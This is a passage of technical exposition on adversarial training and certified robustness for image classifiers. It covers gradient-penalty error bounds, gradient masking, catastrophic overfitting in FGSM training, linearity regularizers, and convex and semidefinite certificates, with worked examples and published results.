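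(1/ε) · { E[average of u after the step − u(x), if y = 0] + E[u(x) − average of u after the step, if y = 1] }

For fixed random walks, this is linear in u. Each walk is a transport plan of order ∞ with budget ε for one class.

The formula helps with the lack of differentiability that Bungert and Schmitt object to in adversarial training. They show that when the input space is compact, as the legal pixel range is for images, the subgradients of TV_ε at u are exactly those given by pairs of optimal random walks. Each subgradient is the change in the distribution of mass caused by the step, divided by ε, with opposite signs for the two classes. If an example has two equally bad perturbations, its mass can split between them in any proportion, and each split gives a valid subgradient. But these are subgradients with respect to the function u, and training a network changes its weights, on which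 u depends nonlinearly. Bungert and Schmitt describe their work as a first step and suggest that algorithms that alternate between the original and dual variables, already successful in removing noise from images, could be adapted to this problem.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, had made a similar change for general losses and any number of classes. They replace the worst perturbation of each example with a probability density over the allowed perturbations, and the worst-case loss with the average loss under the best density. Their closed form for that density is proportional to

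max(ℓ(x + δ) − μ, 0)

where μ is a threshold that can differ between examples. Perturbations with a loss below μ get no probability, and the rest get more the higher their loss.

For example, let the loss be 1 + δ for δ between −1 and 1, so that its maximum is 2. The average loss under this density is 1.33 with μ = 0 and 1.67 with μ = 1. As μ approaches 2, the average does too, but it never reaches 2 because a density can't put all its mass on one point. Robey and colleagues present the density as an exact solution, which is true if there is a limit on how concentrated it may be. Without that limit, a higher μ always gives a higher average, unless the loss is flat at its maximum. Bungert and Schmitt have the same problem when they extend their dual to functions with jumps, because their dual variables are then densities too, and usually none of them attains the maximum.

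In practice, Robey and colleagues set μ to zero and sample perturbations approximately from the resulting density with Langevin Monte Carlo, which adds random noise to gradient steps. PGD is a special case of their algorithm. They used the algorithm with a limit on the clean loss to train a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The classifier got more than 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images right and more than 50% under attack. This is evidence for the sampling algorithm and the limit together, but it doesn't show that the algorithm finds the exact maximum.

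Neither rewriting makes the exact worst case easy to compute. The new problem is linear, but its unknown is a distribution on each ball. If each of the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image can change in ten ways, such a distribution has 10³⁰⁷² weights. An optimal distribution puts all its weight on perturbations that solve the original inner maximisation.

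## How far off is the linear approximation for a deep network?

The gradient penalty uses only the slope of the loss at x, so its error depends on how fast the slope changes inside the perturbation ball. Gong and colleagues describe this with a constant λ. A loss is λ-smooth if

‖∇ℓ(x′) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂ ≤ λ‖x′ − x‖₂ for all x and x′

For such a loss, the tangent is off by at most λr²/2 at any perturbation of ℓ2 length r or less. To see why, move from x to x + δ in a straight line. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from g by at most λt‖δ‖₂, so the slope along δ differs from ⟨g, δ⟩ by at most λt‖δ‖₂². Adding up these differences gives

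|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ⟨g, δ⟩| ≤ ∫₀¹ λt‖δ‖₂² dt = λ‖δ‖₂²/2 ≤ λr²/2

If two functions differ by at most λr²/2 everywhere on the ball, their maxima over the ball also differ by at most λr²/2. The true worst-case loss is therefore within λr²/2 of ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗.

For an ℓ2 ball, where ε = r, the approximation error is at most λr/(2‖g‖₂) times the penalty. This relative bound is proportional to the radius and inversely proportional to the gradient norm, so the guarantee is weakest where the penalty has already made the gradient small.

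### Small pixel changes, long perturbations

FGSM changes every entry of the image by ε, so its perturbation has ℓ2 length ε√d and the error bound is λε²d/2. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 entries, the usual radius of 8/255 gives a length of 1.74 and a bound of about 1.5λ. ImageNet images usually have 150,528 entries after cropping, so even at the smaller radius of 4/255 the length is 6.1 and the bound is about 18.5λ. The usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.125λ.

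The penalty also grows with the number of pixels. If every entry of g has size a, the penalty is εda, and the ratio of the error bound to the penalty is λε/(2a). Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in many standard networks a shrinks like 1/√d at the start of training. If λ stayed the same, the ratio would be seven times as large for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10 at equal ε.

The bound is pessimistic because λ has to cover the direction of largest curvature. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) estimated the curvature of a ResNet-18's loss around 100 test images and found that it was large in only a few directions. A random perturbation would mostly miss these directions, but the gradient tends to align with them. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradient and the direction of largest curvature averaged 0.43 in absolute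 value, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. It was 0.90 after some extra epochs of adversarial training.

### Two-sided bounds for a quadratic cost

Now let the adversary choose any δ at a cost of (γ/2)‖δ‖₂², and let G be the largest value of ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − (γ/2)‖δ‖₂². By the error bound, this expression lies between

⟨g, δ⟩ − ((γ + λ)/2)‖δ‖₂² and ⟨g, δ⟩ − ((γ − λ)/2)‖δ‖₂²

For a positive number k, the maximum of ⟨g, δ⟩ − (k/2)‖δ‖₂² is ‖g‖₂²/(2k), at δ = g/k. So if γ is larger than λ,

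‖g‖₂²/(2(γ + λ)) ≤ G ≤ ‖g‖₂²/(2(γ − λ))

The gradient penalty for this cost is ‖g‖₂²/(2γ), which lies between the two bounds. The true gain is between 0.91 and 1.11 times the penalty when γ = 10λ, and between 0.67 and 2 times the penalty when γ = 2λ. Quadratic losses with curvature −λ and λ attain the lower and upper bounds, respectively, so no better bounds exist for λ-smooth losses in general.

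These ratios don't depend on the gradient, because the worst perturbation under the quadratic cost shrinks as the gradient does. If g is zero, G is zero too, whereas in a hard ball the loss could still rise by λr²/2. The condition γ > λ also gives Sinha and colleagues' inner problem a single peak (their cost has no factor ½, so their threshold is half as large). Its drawback, as described earlier, is that the adversary can't move far.

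### The sign of the error

Since the penalty is too low for convex losses and too high for concave ones, its error has no fixed sign for a deep network. For two classes and cross-entropy, the matrix of second derivatives shows where the curvature comes from. Let m be the margin and p the probability of the correct class. Then

H = p(1 − p)·∇m∇mᵀ − (1 − p)·∇²m

The ∇m∇mᵀ term comes from the curvature of the cross-entropy and never curves the loss downwards. The ∇²m term comes from the curvature of the network and can curve the loss either way.

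Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, argue that the upward-curving part comes to dominate during training because the other part shrinks with the network's errors. If they are right, the penalty usually underestimates the worst case on training data. The argument is incomplete because the coefficients of both parts shrink together. At p = 0.99, they are 0.0099 and 0.01. Their plots of the loss around a few CIFAR-10 images, along the directions of largest and smallest curvature, are better evidence. The surfaces looked convex after ten epochs but not after one.

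To find the worst perturbation in an ℓ2 ball, Mehouachi and Jabari use the iteration described earlier for convex losses, which recomputes the gradient at the perturbed input and rescales it to length ε. They give 2ελ/‖g‖₂ < 1 as the condition for convergence. Under this condition, the relative error bound λε/(2‖g‖₂) is below 1/4.

### Kinks in ReLU networks

A ReLU network has no finite λ because its gradient jumps, so the linear approximation can miss the entire increase in loss even within a small ball. For example, the loss max(0, 10(δ − 0.05)) has zero slope at δ = 0, so the penalty for a radius of 0.1 is 0, but the loss at δ = 0.1 is 0.5.

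Along a straight path, a piecewise linear function differs from its tangent by a sum over the kinks the path crosses. Each kink contributes the change in slope times the distance remaining after it. The example has one kink, which contributes 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. This formula is exact for the raw scores of a ReLU network. Upward and downward kinks partly cancel, and the cross-entropy adds curvature.

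Smoothing the kink makes λ finite but doesn't make the tangent approximation much better. Replacing max(0, t) with ln(1 + e^(100t))/100, which differs from it by less than 0.01, gives λ = 2,500 in the example. The bound is then 12.5, while the actual error is still 0.5. As the bend gets sharper, the bound grows without limit, but the actual error doesn't change. So when no finite λ exists, the bound is useless, but the approximation may be good or bad.

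For the same reason, second derivatives at a single point are uninformative. The scores of a ReLU network have zero curvature almost everywhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead measure curvature as (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x))/h, where z is a unit vector and h is the distance between the two points. In the example, h = 0.04 gives 0 and h = 0.1 gives 100, so h has to be comparable to the size of the attack.

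### Measurements on trained networks

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the error directly. They defined it as

E = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ⟨g, δ⟩|

and searched for the maximum with 50 steps of PGD, so their values are lower bounds. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, changing only the number of PGD steps in training. The last column gives accuracy under an attack that tries every wrong class in turn.

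| PGD steps in training | Typical E | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

A rise of 10 in the cross-entropy divides the probability of the correct class by about 22,000, so the linear approximation is useless for the networks with one or two training steps. For the other networks, its error on typical images is at most a few tenths.

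A test that takes less compute is to compare FGSM, a one-step attack, with a longer attack, since FGSM is optimal if the loss is linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 kept 38.0% accuracy against FGSM at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.2% against 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples, it kept 61.0% against FGSM and 56.9% against PGD. The linear approximation fails on an ordinary network even at half the usual radius, but works fairly well on a network that is already robust. This is a problem for the gradient penalty, which assumes linearity but has no term that enforces it.

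All of these networks, and those that Mehouachi and Jabari measured in 2025, were convolutional image classifiers. The results are weak evidence about transformers, whose attention layers make the loss nonlinear in other ways.

### Gradient masking

Training can reduce a gradient penalty by flattening the loss at the data points and leaving it steep nearby. This is gradient masking, and the loss with a kink at 0.05 is a simple case. A result by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shows how little protection it provides. Suppose the loss is quadratic near x, the classifier makes a mistake once the loss has risen by c, and the largest curvature is ν > 0. Then the shortest perturbation that causes a mistake has ℓ2 length at least

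(‖g‖₂/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1)

with equality if the gradient points along the direction of largest curvature. The linear approximation predicts c/‖g‖₂. The table compares the two for c = 1 and ν = 100, assuming equality.

| Gradient norm | Distance predicted by the tangent | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.132 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.140 |

Shrinking the gradient a hundredfold multiplies the linear estimate of the distance to a mistake by a hundred, but the actual distance less than doubles. The actual distance cannot exceed √(2c/ν), which is 0.141 here, unless the curvature ν also falls.

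Masking also makes gradient-based attacks misleading as tests, because the attacks start from a flat spot or in a useless direction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that masked gradients give a false sense of security, and cite work that broke such defences by replacing the masked gradients with approximations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked one of their own networks with SPSA, an attack that uses only loss values. The network's accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA and 41.1% under 100-step PGD, so the gradient-free attack did not reveal a lower overall accuracy than PGD had. Qin and colleagues consider it a warning sign of masking when the worst perturbation looks like random noise, as it did for their network trained with two PGD steps.

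### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training evaluates the true loss at x + δ, so making the loss flat at x isn't enough to make the training objective small. But δ is still computed from the linear approximation at x, so training can lower the objective by changing the curvature of the loss so that the FGSM perturbation becomes harmless while other perturbations remain harmful. When this happens suddenly, it is called catastrophic overfitting.

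*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 whose accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point in the ball, is 1 for a linear loss. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss. The linear approximation can therefore be good early in training and poor for the finished network.

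Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise. On clean images its output was mostly negative, so most of its ReLUs were off, but a little random noise switched nearly half of them on. Removing this filter raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The error in this network clearly comes from crossing kinks, though they could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

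The length of the perturbation matters as well. Wong and colleagues had proposed starting FGSM from a random point in the ball, and thought it helped by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to a corner of the ball, which removes that variety. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD. Their own explanation is that the random start shortens the perturbation. With a step of size α, its root-mean-square length is

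√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

At the recommended α = 1.25ε, the random start gives r = 0.89ε√d, which cuts the bound λr²/2 by 21%. Reducing the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, with no randomness, worked almost as well. With early stopping, accuracy under attack was 45.35% for the smaller step, 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step. The random start raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was still 0% at 10/255.

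Results on ImageNet conflict. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the random-start version collapse after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. In figures that Mehouachi and Jabari take from earlier work, plain FGSM ends at 0.08% and the random-start version at 16.49%. The networks in those figures started from pre-trained weights, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not repeat their run with other random seeds, so either the pre-training or the single seed might explain the conflict.

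Researchers still disagree about what sets off the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points to training examples whose loss falls after the FGSM step, although the linear approximation predicts a rise of ε‖g‖₁. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, and a penalty that discourages them prevents it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network has learned to associate with an answer. That would explain why accuracy under FGSM can double while robustness disappears. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the weights. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021)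 found, in a simple network, that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary.

### Concentrated gradients

Mehouachi and Jabari's 2025 explanation is that catastrophic overfitting occurs when a few pixels dominate the gradient and the adversary nevertheless moves every pixel by ε. They measure concentration with a participation ratio,

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)²

which is d when all entries of g have equal size and 1 when only one is nonzero. The cosine of the angle between g and the FGSM perturbation is √(PR₁/d). If 30 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 gradient entries are equally large and the rest are tiny, the angle is about 84 degrees, so FGSM moves almost at right angles to the gradient.

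The error bound shows why a concentrated gradient could be harmful. As the gradient becomes more concentrated, the ℓ∞ penalty ε‖g‖₁ = ε‖g‖₂·√PR₁ falls while the error bound λε²d/2 stays the same, so the predicted gain shrinks relative to the possible error. In Mehouachi and Jabari's CIFAR-10 experiment, the participation ratio PR₁ dropped sharply just as robustness collapsed. That timing fits their account, but the drop could also be an effect of the collapse.

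Their remedy replaces the ℓ∞ ball in FGSM with an ℓp ball, using the closed-form perturbation that Lyu and colleagues derived. No fixed p worked well on all the datasets. On CIFAR-10, training with p of 32 or more eventually collapsed, while low values such as 2 and 4 gave only 20–40% accuracy under attack across the datasets. So they choose p separately for each example, lowering it when the gradient is concentrated. Training takes 1.02 times as long as with FGSM. With a noisy start and an added consistency term, the method reached 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, within half a point of the best one-step methods. On ImageNet at 6/255, the adaptive method alone reached 19.79% accuracy under attack.

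These results don't separate the effect of concentration from that of length, because lowering p at a fixed ε also shortens the perturbation. At p = 32, its ℓ2 length on CIFAR-10 is at most 78% of FGSM's. The same problem affects the observation that prompted the work. Mehouachi and Jabari saw ℓ∞ training collapse at 8/255 and ℓ2 training remain stable at 32/255, but the ℓ∞ perturbation is 14 times as long in ℓ2 norm. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments had already shown that a much smaller reduction in length helps.

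### Penalties on non-linearity

Another approach is to train the network so that the linear approximation holds. By the definition of E,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗ + E

which suggests adding E to the gradient penalty. Qin and colleagues' local linearity regularizer (LLR) does roughly this. It searches for the perturbation δ′ at which the tangent is most wrong and minimises

ℓ(x) + a·E + b·|⟨g, δ′⟩|

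for chosen weights a and b. This isn't the upper bound itself, since |⟨g, δ′⟩| can be smaller than ε‖g‖∗ and the search can miss the largest error. Guaranteed bounds require other methods.

Penalising E alone also limits the gradient. Let δ be the perturbation that most increases the tangent. At x − δ the tangent equals ℓ(x) − ε‖g‖∗, and the loss is at most E higher. Cross-entropy is never negative, so ε‖g‖∗ ≤ ℓ(x) + E, and the worst-case loss is at most 2(ℓ(x) + E). Qin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a quadratic approximation. In their experiments, dropping the gradient term lowered accuracy under attack from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet, so the term is still useful in practice.

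LLR still needs an inner search, but a short one is enough. On CIFAR-10, two-step LLR reached 44.50% accuracy under attack, while two-step adversarial training got 0%. One-step LLR got only 1.60%. On ImageNet at 4/255, training took 7 hours with two-step LLR and 36 hours with 30-step adversarial training on the same hardware. On 1,000 test images, accuracy under attack was 47.0% with LLR and 39.7% with adversarial training. At 16/255, LLR got 6.1% under attack and adversarial training got 6.3%, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

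Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' curvature regularization (CURE) avoids the search. It adds

c·‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂²

to the clean loss, where z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1. For a quadratic loss this is ch²‖Hz‖₂², a penalty on curvature along the direction of attack. It requires two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack, and they applied it for only 20 epochs to a network that was already trained. A wide residual network then kept 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, against 45.8% with adversarial training. A stronger attack by Qin and colleagues reduced a published CURE network to 37.57%.

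GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, keeps FGSM training and adds a multiple of

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

where η is a random point in the ball. With it, FGSM training did not collapse even at 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. It makes training about three times as slow, because updating the weights requires differentiating the gradients again (double backpropagation).

The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so GradAlign corrects the direction of the worst perturbation but not the value of the penalty. Suppose the slope of a one-dimensional loss is 1 up to δ = 0.05 and 10 beyond it. The alignment is 1, but at radius 0.1 the gradient penalty is 0.1 while the loss actually rises by 0.55. FGSM training isn't affected, because it steps in the right direction and uses the true loss at the new point. A network trained with the gradient penalty would need a correction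 that also limits changes in the gradient's size, as LLR and CURE do.

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, designed their penalty, ELLE, to avoid the extra computation of double backpropagation. In principle, one can test linearity without gradients, because a linear function's value midway between two points is the average of its values at those points. Abad Rocamora et al. also adjust the penalty's strength during training and report that this helps most at large radii.

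| Method | What it adds to training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| LLR | Largest error of the tangent, plus the slope towards that point | A short search for each example |
| CURE | Squared change in the gradient along the FGSM direction | Two backward passes |
| GradAlign | Change in the gradient's direction at a random nearby point | About three times FGSM's training time |
| ELLE | A local linearity penalty | Less than earlier linearity penalties, with no double backpropagation |

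## Can duality give a guaranteed bound instead of an estimate?

Penalties on non-linearity make the tangent more accurate, but they leave open how high the loss really goes. Duality can settle this from above. In a dual problem for a maximisation, every feasible point gives an upper bound on the maximum, a property called weak duality. The trust-region problem was an example, since every large enough μ gave a valid bound. Write B(θ, z) for the bound at weights θ and dual point z. Then

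max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ≤ B(θ, z) for every feasible z

so training can minimise B over θ and z together. The min-max problem becomes an ordinary minimisation. A poor z only loosens the bound, whereas a failed search in PGD training makes the objective too low. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, argue that this makes an upper bound safer to train on. Minimising a lower bound draws the optimiser towards weights where the bound is loose, because the loss looks small there. Minimising an upper bound drives it away from them.

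The methods below bound a rival class's lead f(x), which is its score minus the correct class's score. If every rival's lead is negative over the whole ball, no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. A proof of this is called a certificate, and certified accuracy is the share of test examples that have one.

### The largest gradient in the ball

The simplest bound follows from adding up the slope along the straight path from x to x + δ:

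f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇f(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt ≤ f(x) + ε · max over x′ in the ball of ‖∇f(x′)‖∗

This has the same form as the gradient penalty but uses the largest gradient anywhere in the ball instead of the gradient at x, so gradient masking can't lower it.

The largest gradient is hard to find too. Raghunathan and colleagues bound it for ℓ∞ perturbations and networks with one hidden layer. The gradient of f is then Σ vⱼsⱼwⱼ, where wⱼ holds the input weights of unit j, vⱼ is its output weight in f, and sⱼ is the slope of its activation, which is 0 or 1 for a ReLU. They let each sⱼ be any number from 0 to 1, whether or not some input in the ball produces it. Because ℓ1 is dual to ℓ∞, the largest gradient norm is at most

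max over s in [0, 1]ᵐ and t in [−1, 1]ᵈ of Σ vⱼsⱼ⟨wⱼ, t⟩

The objective multiplies the unknowns s and t together, which makes the problem similar to max-cut. Semidefinite programming gives an efficiently computable bound. Rescaling s to [−1, 1] and putting 1, t and s into one vector q with D = 1 + d + m entries turns the objective into ¼qᵀMq, where the matrix M depends only on the weights. This equals ¼⟨M, P⟩ with P = qqᵀ, a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1. Allowing every matrix with these two properties, not only those of the form qqᵀ, gives a convex problem whose maximum is at least as large as the original.

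Its dual is simple enough to train on. For any vector c,

⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D·λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0)

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all are negative. To see this, write ⟨M, P⟩ as ⟨M − diag(c), P⟩ + Σ cᵢPᵢᵢ and use the fact that the diagonal of P sums to at most D. Training updates c along with the weights, and each update needs only a top eigenvector for each pair of classes. Solving the semidefinite programs from scratch took about ten minutes per pair, or eight hours for one MNIST network.

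Their MNIST network had 500 hidden units and misclassified 4.2% of clean digits. They proved that no ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 could raise its error rate above 35%, and PGD raised it to about 15%. An adversarially trained network of the same shape had a PGD error of 11%, but the proven upper bound on its error was much higher.

### Wong and Kolter's backward pass

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) bounds f for ReLU networks of any depth. For an ℓ∞ ball, the method has four steps.

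1. Find a range [l, u] for each unit's input. In the first hidden layer this is ⟨w, x⟩ + b ± ε‖w‖₁. For a unit in a later layer, apply the remaining steps to the part of the network that feeds it.
2. Relax each ReLU. A unit with u ≤ 0 always outputs zero, and one with l ≥ 0 passes its input through. For an uncertain unit, with l < 0 < u, the graph of output against input is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). Replace it with the triangle that has these three corners.
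3. Take the dual. Maximising f over everything the triangles allow is a linear program, but solving one for every example and rival class would be too slow. Any feasible dual point gives a valid bound instead.
4. Compute such a point with a backward pass. Start with 1 at the rival's score and −1 at the correct one, and multiply back through the weights as in ordinary backpropagation. At each ReLU, multiply by 0 if the unit is always off, by 1 if it is always on, and by u/(u − l) if it is uncertain. This last number is the slope of the triangle's long edge.

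Let ĝ be the result at the input and νⱼ the value at unit j after multiplying by its slope. The bound is

f(x + δ) ≤ ⟨ĝ, x⟩ + β + ε‖ĝ‖₁ + Σ |lⱼ|·max(νⱼ, 0), summed over the uncertain units

where β is the sum of all the biases, each multiplied by the backward value at its position. The vector ĝ takes the place of the input gradient. If no unit is uncertain, ĝ is the gradient of f, the last sum disappears, and the bound is exact, as it was for a ball inside one linear region. For other norms, the dual norm replaces ℓ1.

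Both penalty terms are convex conjugates. ε‖ĝ‖₁ is the support function of the perturbation ball, and each term in the sum is the support function of a triangle. Suppose an uncertain unit receives the value ν̂ from above and passes ν down. The triangle's support function is then the maximum of ν̂·output − ν·input over the triangle. This maximum occurs at a corner, so it is the largest of 0, −lν and u(ν̂ − ν). With ν = uν̂/(u − l), the last two both equal |l|ν, so the result is |l|·max(ν, 0).

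When ν̂ is negative, any slope from 0 to 1 is feasible. Wong and Kolter use u/(u − l) here as well, which makes the whole backward pass linear. (They describe it as the largest slope that doesn't increase the bound. The triangle's own term is in fact zero for every slope from 0 to 1, and the choice matters only through its effect on ĝ and the layers below.)

On MNIST at radius 0.1, a convolutional network trained on this bound had a clean error of 1.80%, a PGD error of 4.11% and a guaranteed upper bound of 5.82%. Its worst-case error on the test set therefore lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. An ordinary network with a clean error of 1.07% had a PGD error of 81.68% and an upper bound of 100%. Training on the bound raised clean error more on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, from 9.36% to 21.73%, and the worst-case error was between 31.63% and 34.53%.

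Finding the ranges requires a pass for every input dimension and every uncertain unit. Training the MNIST network took five hours, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

### A network with two hidden units

Let the input be x = (0, 0) and let the adversary change each entry by up to 1. The two hidden units receive

h₁ = δ₁ + δ₂ − 1 and h₂ = δ₁ − δ₂ + 1

and the rival's lead is f = 4·max(h₁, 0) + max(h₂, 0) − 6. With no perturbation, the first unit is off, the second outputs 1, and f = −5.

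Because f is convex in δ, its maximum, the true worst case, is at a corner of the square. That maximum is −1, at δ = (1, 1), where both units output 1, so the classifier is robust.

The gradient at x comes only from the second unit and equals (1, −1). The tangent therefore leaves out the first unit and gives −5 + 2 = −3, at the corner (1, −1).

For the dual bound, h₁ ranges from −3 to 1 and h₂ from −1 to 3, so both units are uncertain, with slopes 1/4 and 3/4. Multiplying the output weights by the slopes gives ν = (1, 0.75). Then ĝ = 1·(1, 1) + 0.75·(1, −1) = (1.75, 0.25), whose ℓ1 norm is 2. The biases contribute −6 − 1 + 0.75 = −6.25, and the uncertain units add 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.75 = 3.75. The bound is −6.25 + 3.75 + 2 = −0.5, which certifies the example because it is negative. The signs of ĝ also identify the true worst corner, unlike those of the gradient.

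The table adds three looser bounds. Interval bounds let each unit take its highest output independently, which gives 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 − 6 = 1. The largest gradient in the square is (5, 3), with ℓ1 norm 8, which gives a bound of −5 + 8 = 3. The semidefinite relaxation raises this bound slightly. The last column is the cross-entropy for two classes, ln(1 + eᶠ).

| Method | Lead f | Loss |
|---|---|---|
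| No perturbation | −5 | 0.007 |
| Gradient penalty on the loss | – | 0.020 |
| Tangent of the lead | −3 | 0.049 |
| True worst case | −1 | 0.313 |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | −0.5 | 0.474 |
| Interval bounds | 1 | 1.313 |
| Largest gradient in the ball | 3 | 3.049 |
| Semidefinite bound on that gradient | 3.06 | 3.110 |

### Where the gap comes from

A linear program and its dual have the same optimal value, so the gap of 0.5 in the example must come from the triangles. At δ = (1, 1) the second unit's input is 1 and its true output is 1, but the long edge of its triangle allows an output of 0.75 × (1 + 1) = 1.5. The gap would disappear at either end of the input's range, but h₂ reaches 3 only at (1, −1), where the first unit is off.

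Fixed slopes can add to the gap. If the second unit's output weight is −1 instead of 1, and the constant is dropped, the true maximum of 4·max(h₁, 0) − max(h₂, 0) is 3. The fixed slope of 3/4 gives a bound of 3.25, while a slope of 1 gives exactly 3.

In deeper networks, loose ranges in one layer make the triangles in the next layer larger. Wong and Kolter illustrate this using a random network with four hidden layers. For one small perturbation ball, an output with a true range of 1.81 to 1.85 had interval bounds of −11.68 and 13.47, while the triangle method gave bounds close to the true range. The triangle bound also loosens as the radius grows, because more units become uncertain.

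With more than two classes, the method separately bounds each incorrect class's lead over the correct class, then puts all the bounds into one cross-entropy loss. As with linear classifiers, this can combine leads that no single perturbation produces together.

Applying a semidefinite relaxation to the ReLUs instead of the gradient can give a tighter bound. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang extended the approach to ReLU networks of any depth and obtained meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without regard to the relaxation. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020), Zhang proved that, for a least-squares version of the attack problem, this relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explained why it is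 usually conservative for several layers. Since the exact problem is NP-hard, any polynomial-time bound must leave a gap for some networks unless P = NP.

Training can make the gap small for one particular bound. Raghunathan and colleagues compared their MNIST network with one of the same shape that Wong and Kolter had trained on the linear-programming bound. Except in the PGD column, the entries are upper bounds on the error at radius 0.1.

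| Trained on | PGD error | Semidefinite bound | Linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound is nearly useless on the network trained for the other bound, although both networks resist PGD attacks fairly well, so a poor certificate is weak evidence that a network is vulnerable.

### Bounds from robust optimisation

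In *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, Bertsimas and three colleagues expand the whole network at once instead of computing ranges layer by layer. Their approximate robust upper bound (aRUB) linearises each rival's lead fₖ and trains on

ln(1 + Σ exp(fₖ(x) + ε‖∇fₖ(x)‖∗)), summed over the rivals k

This is the closed form for linear classifiers, with ∇fₖ replacing wₖ − w_y. The tangents of the leads are exact as long as the ball stays inside one linear region, unlike the tangent of the cross-entropy.

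Despite its name, aRUB isn't always an upper bound. In the two-unit example it gives 0.049, below the true 0.313. Across networks trained on 46 tabular datasets, in 99% of checks at ℓ∞ radii from 0.0008 to 0.01 it exceeded the loss that PGD found, but at a radius of 1 it did so in only 79%. PGD can miss the worst case, so aRUB may be a true bound less often than this.

The provable version, RUB, works only for ℓ1 balls. For one hidden layer, it splits f into a convex part, the units with positive output weights, and a concave part, the units with negative ones. Conjugates make both parts linear in δ by writing a ReLU, max(a, 0), as the maximum of sa over s between 0 and 1, and −max(a, 0) as the minimum of −ta over t between 0 and 1. The worst case then becomes a maximum over s of a minimum over t. Swapping the maximum and minimum can only raise the value, so the resulting bound may exceed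 the true worst case.

After the swap, any t gives a valid bound. The method sets t to 1 for units that are on at x and to 0 for the rest. Maximising over s restores the positive units' ReLUs, so the remaining function is convex in δ. It therefore reaches its maximum at one of the 2d corners of the ℓ1 ball. For deeper networks, the method repeats the split at each layer.

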